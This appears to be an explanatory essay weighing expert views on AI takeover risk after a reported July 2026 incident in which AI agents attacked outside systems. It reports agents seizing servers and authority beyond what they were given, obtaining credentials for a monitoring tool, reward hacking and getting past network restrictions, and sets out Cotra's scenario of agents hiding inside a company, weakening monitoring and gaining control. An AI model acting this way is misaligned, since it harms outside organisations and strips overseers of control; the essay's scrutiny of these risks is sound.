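Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the July attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. He worries about a more capable group of agents with the same willingness to attack outsiders. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months such a group could be able to take over the entire internet using a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control, and that the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. He wrote in September 2026, so that period ends in September 2027.

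Greater capability could raise every factor in the formula above. An agent that was better at hacking could obtain authority that nobody gave it, spread to more organisations and resist attempts to stop it. This is the strongest reason to think that the losses at PocketOS and Knight are a poor guide to those of the next few years.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the July attack, goes further. She thinks the attack was more than halfway from the reward hacks of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In August, she expected that within about six months agents would be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. They could then recruit newer models, weaken the monitoring and gradually gain control as the company delegated more work to them. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on those systems. Her scenario starts with agents only somewhat more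 capable than today's and depends on people continuing to build better ones.

In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) says the July attack differed from an attempted takeover because the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take full control. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but speaks for himself, still puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

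The missing elements weaken Cotra's claim that we are more than halfway there, because nobody knows whether they will appear easily, or at all. Most of the July agents that tried to hide something were trying to fool an imaginary scorer, not their employers. Her concern about monitoring has firmer support, since agents at OpenAI obtained credentials for a monitoring tool on 19 July.

Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* responds to Amodei by arguing that demonstrated capability, likelihood and consequence should be assessed separately. It notes that scientists on the atomic bomb project feared an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and ruled this out by calculation. Nobody has an equivalent calculation for a swarm of agents. Demonstrated capability includes access to 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, which is serious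 but far from access to the entire internet.

Critics also point to Amodei's financial interests. GZERO Media argues that AI companies benefit from making their models sound extremely powerful before they sell shares to the public. This incentive is a good reason to want independent evidence, but it doesn't show that Amodei is wrong. Anthropic has also accepted some disadvantage, since Amodei says it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

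Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, is more cautious. According to Rai, he called the hacking incidents early warning shots and said current systems cannot cause damage on the scale that may become possible. He thinks major incidents could come as early as 2027 if companies and governments fail to strengthen their security.

### Where the two sides part

Part of the disagreement is about how well tests with reduced safeguards predict behaviour in deployment. The Breakthrough Journal article argues that people have extrapolated far too much from such tests. OpenAI's preliminary finding that its commercial software and instructions can reduce attacks on outside systems more than a hundredfold supports that view. But even a large reduction may leave many incidents when use is heavy. If an agent attacks in 20% of test runs, a hundredfold reduction leaves 0.2%, or 200 attacks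 in 100,000 comparable runs. Ordinary tasks may provoke far fewer attacks. Companies could narrow this disagreement by running the same tasks with and without their safeguards, and publishing the results alongside the attack rate in customers' real work.

Amodei and his critics also disagree about how quickly capability will grow. He says that progress has accelerated drastically since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. The Astra models' success on AISI's Zero Energy network, which GPT-5.6 Sol never solved, points to rapid growth in hacking ability, at least against undefended networks. More capable agents do not automatically gain more authority, because companies decide which credentials to issue. If a bank requires approval for every payment an agent makes, a better model will still need that approval unless it can break the control.

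The remaining question is whether ordinary security is enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger TheZvi accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, though he considers Anthropic's precautions woefully inadequate for more powerful AI. But The Indian Express' *No one ready for smarter AI, OpenAI chief scientist warns in essay* reports Jakub Pachocki's view that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer".

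The answer depends on the kind of failure. A second check or a working limit would probably have saved Knight, and the same measures would stop many mistakes by agents. They offer less protection against an agent that keeps looking for ways around them. OpenAI strengthened its controls after July, but one of its agents got past the network restrictions again in September.
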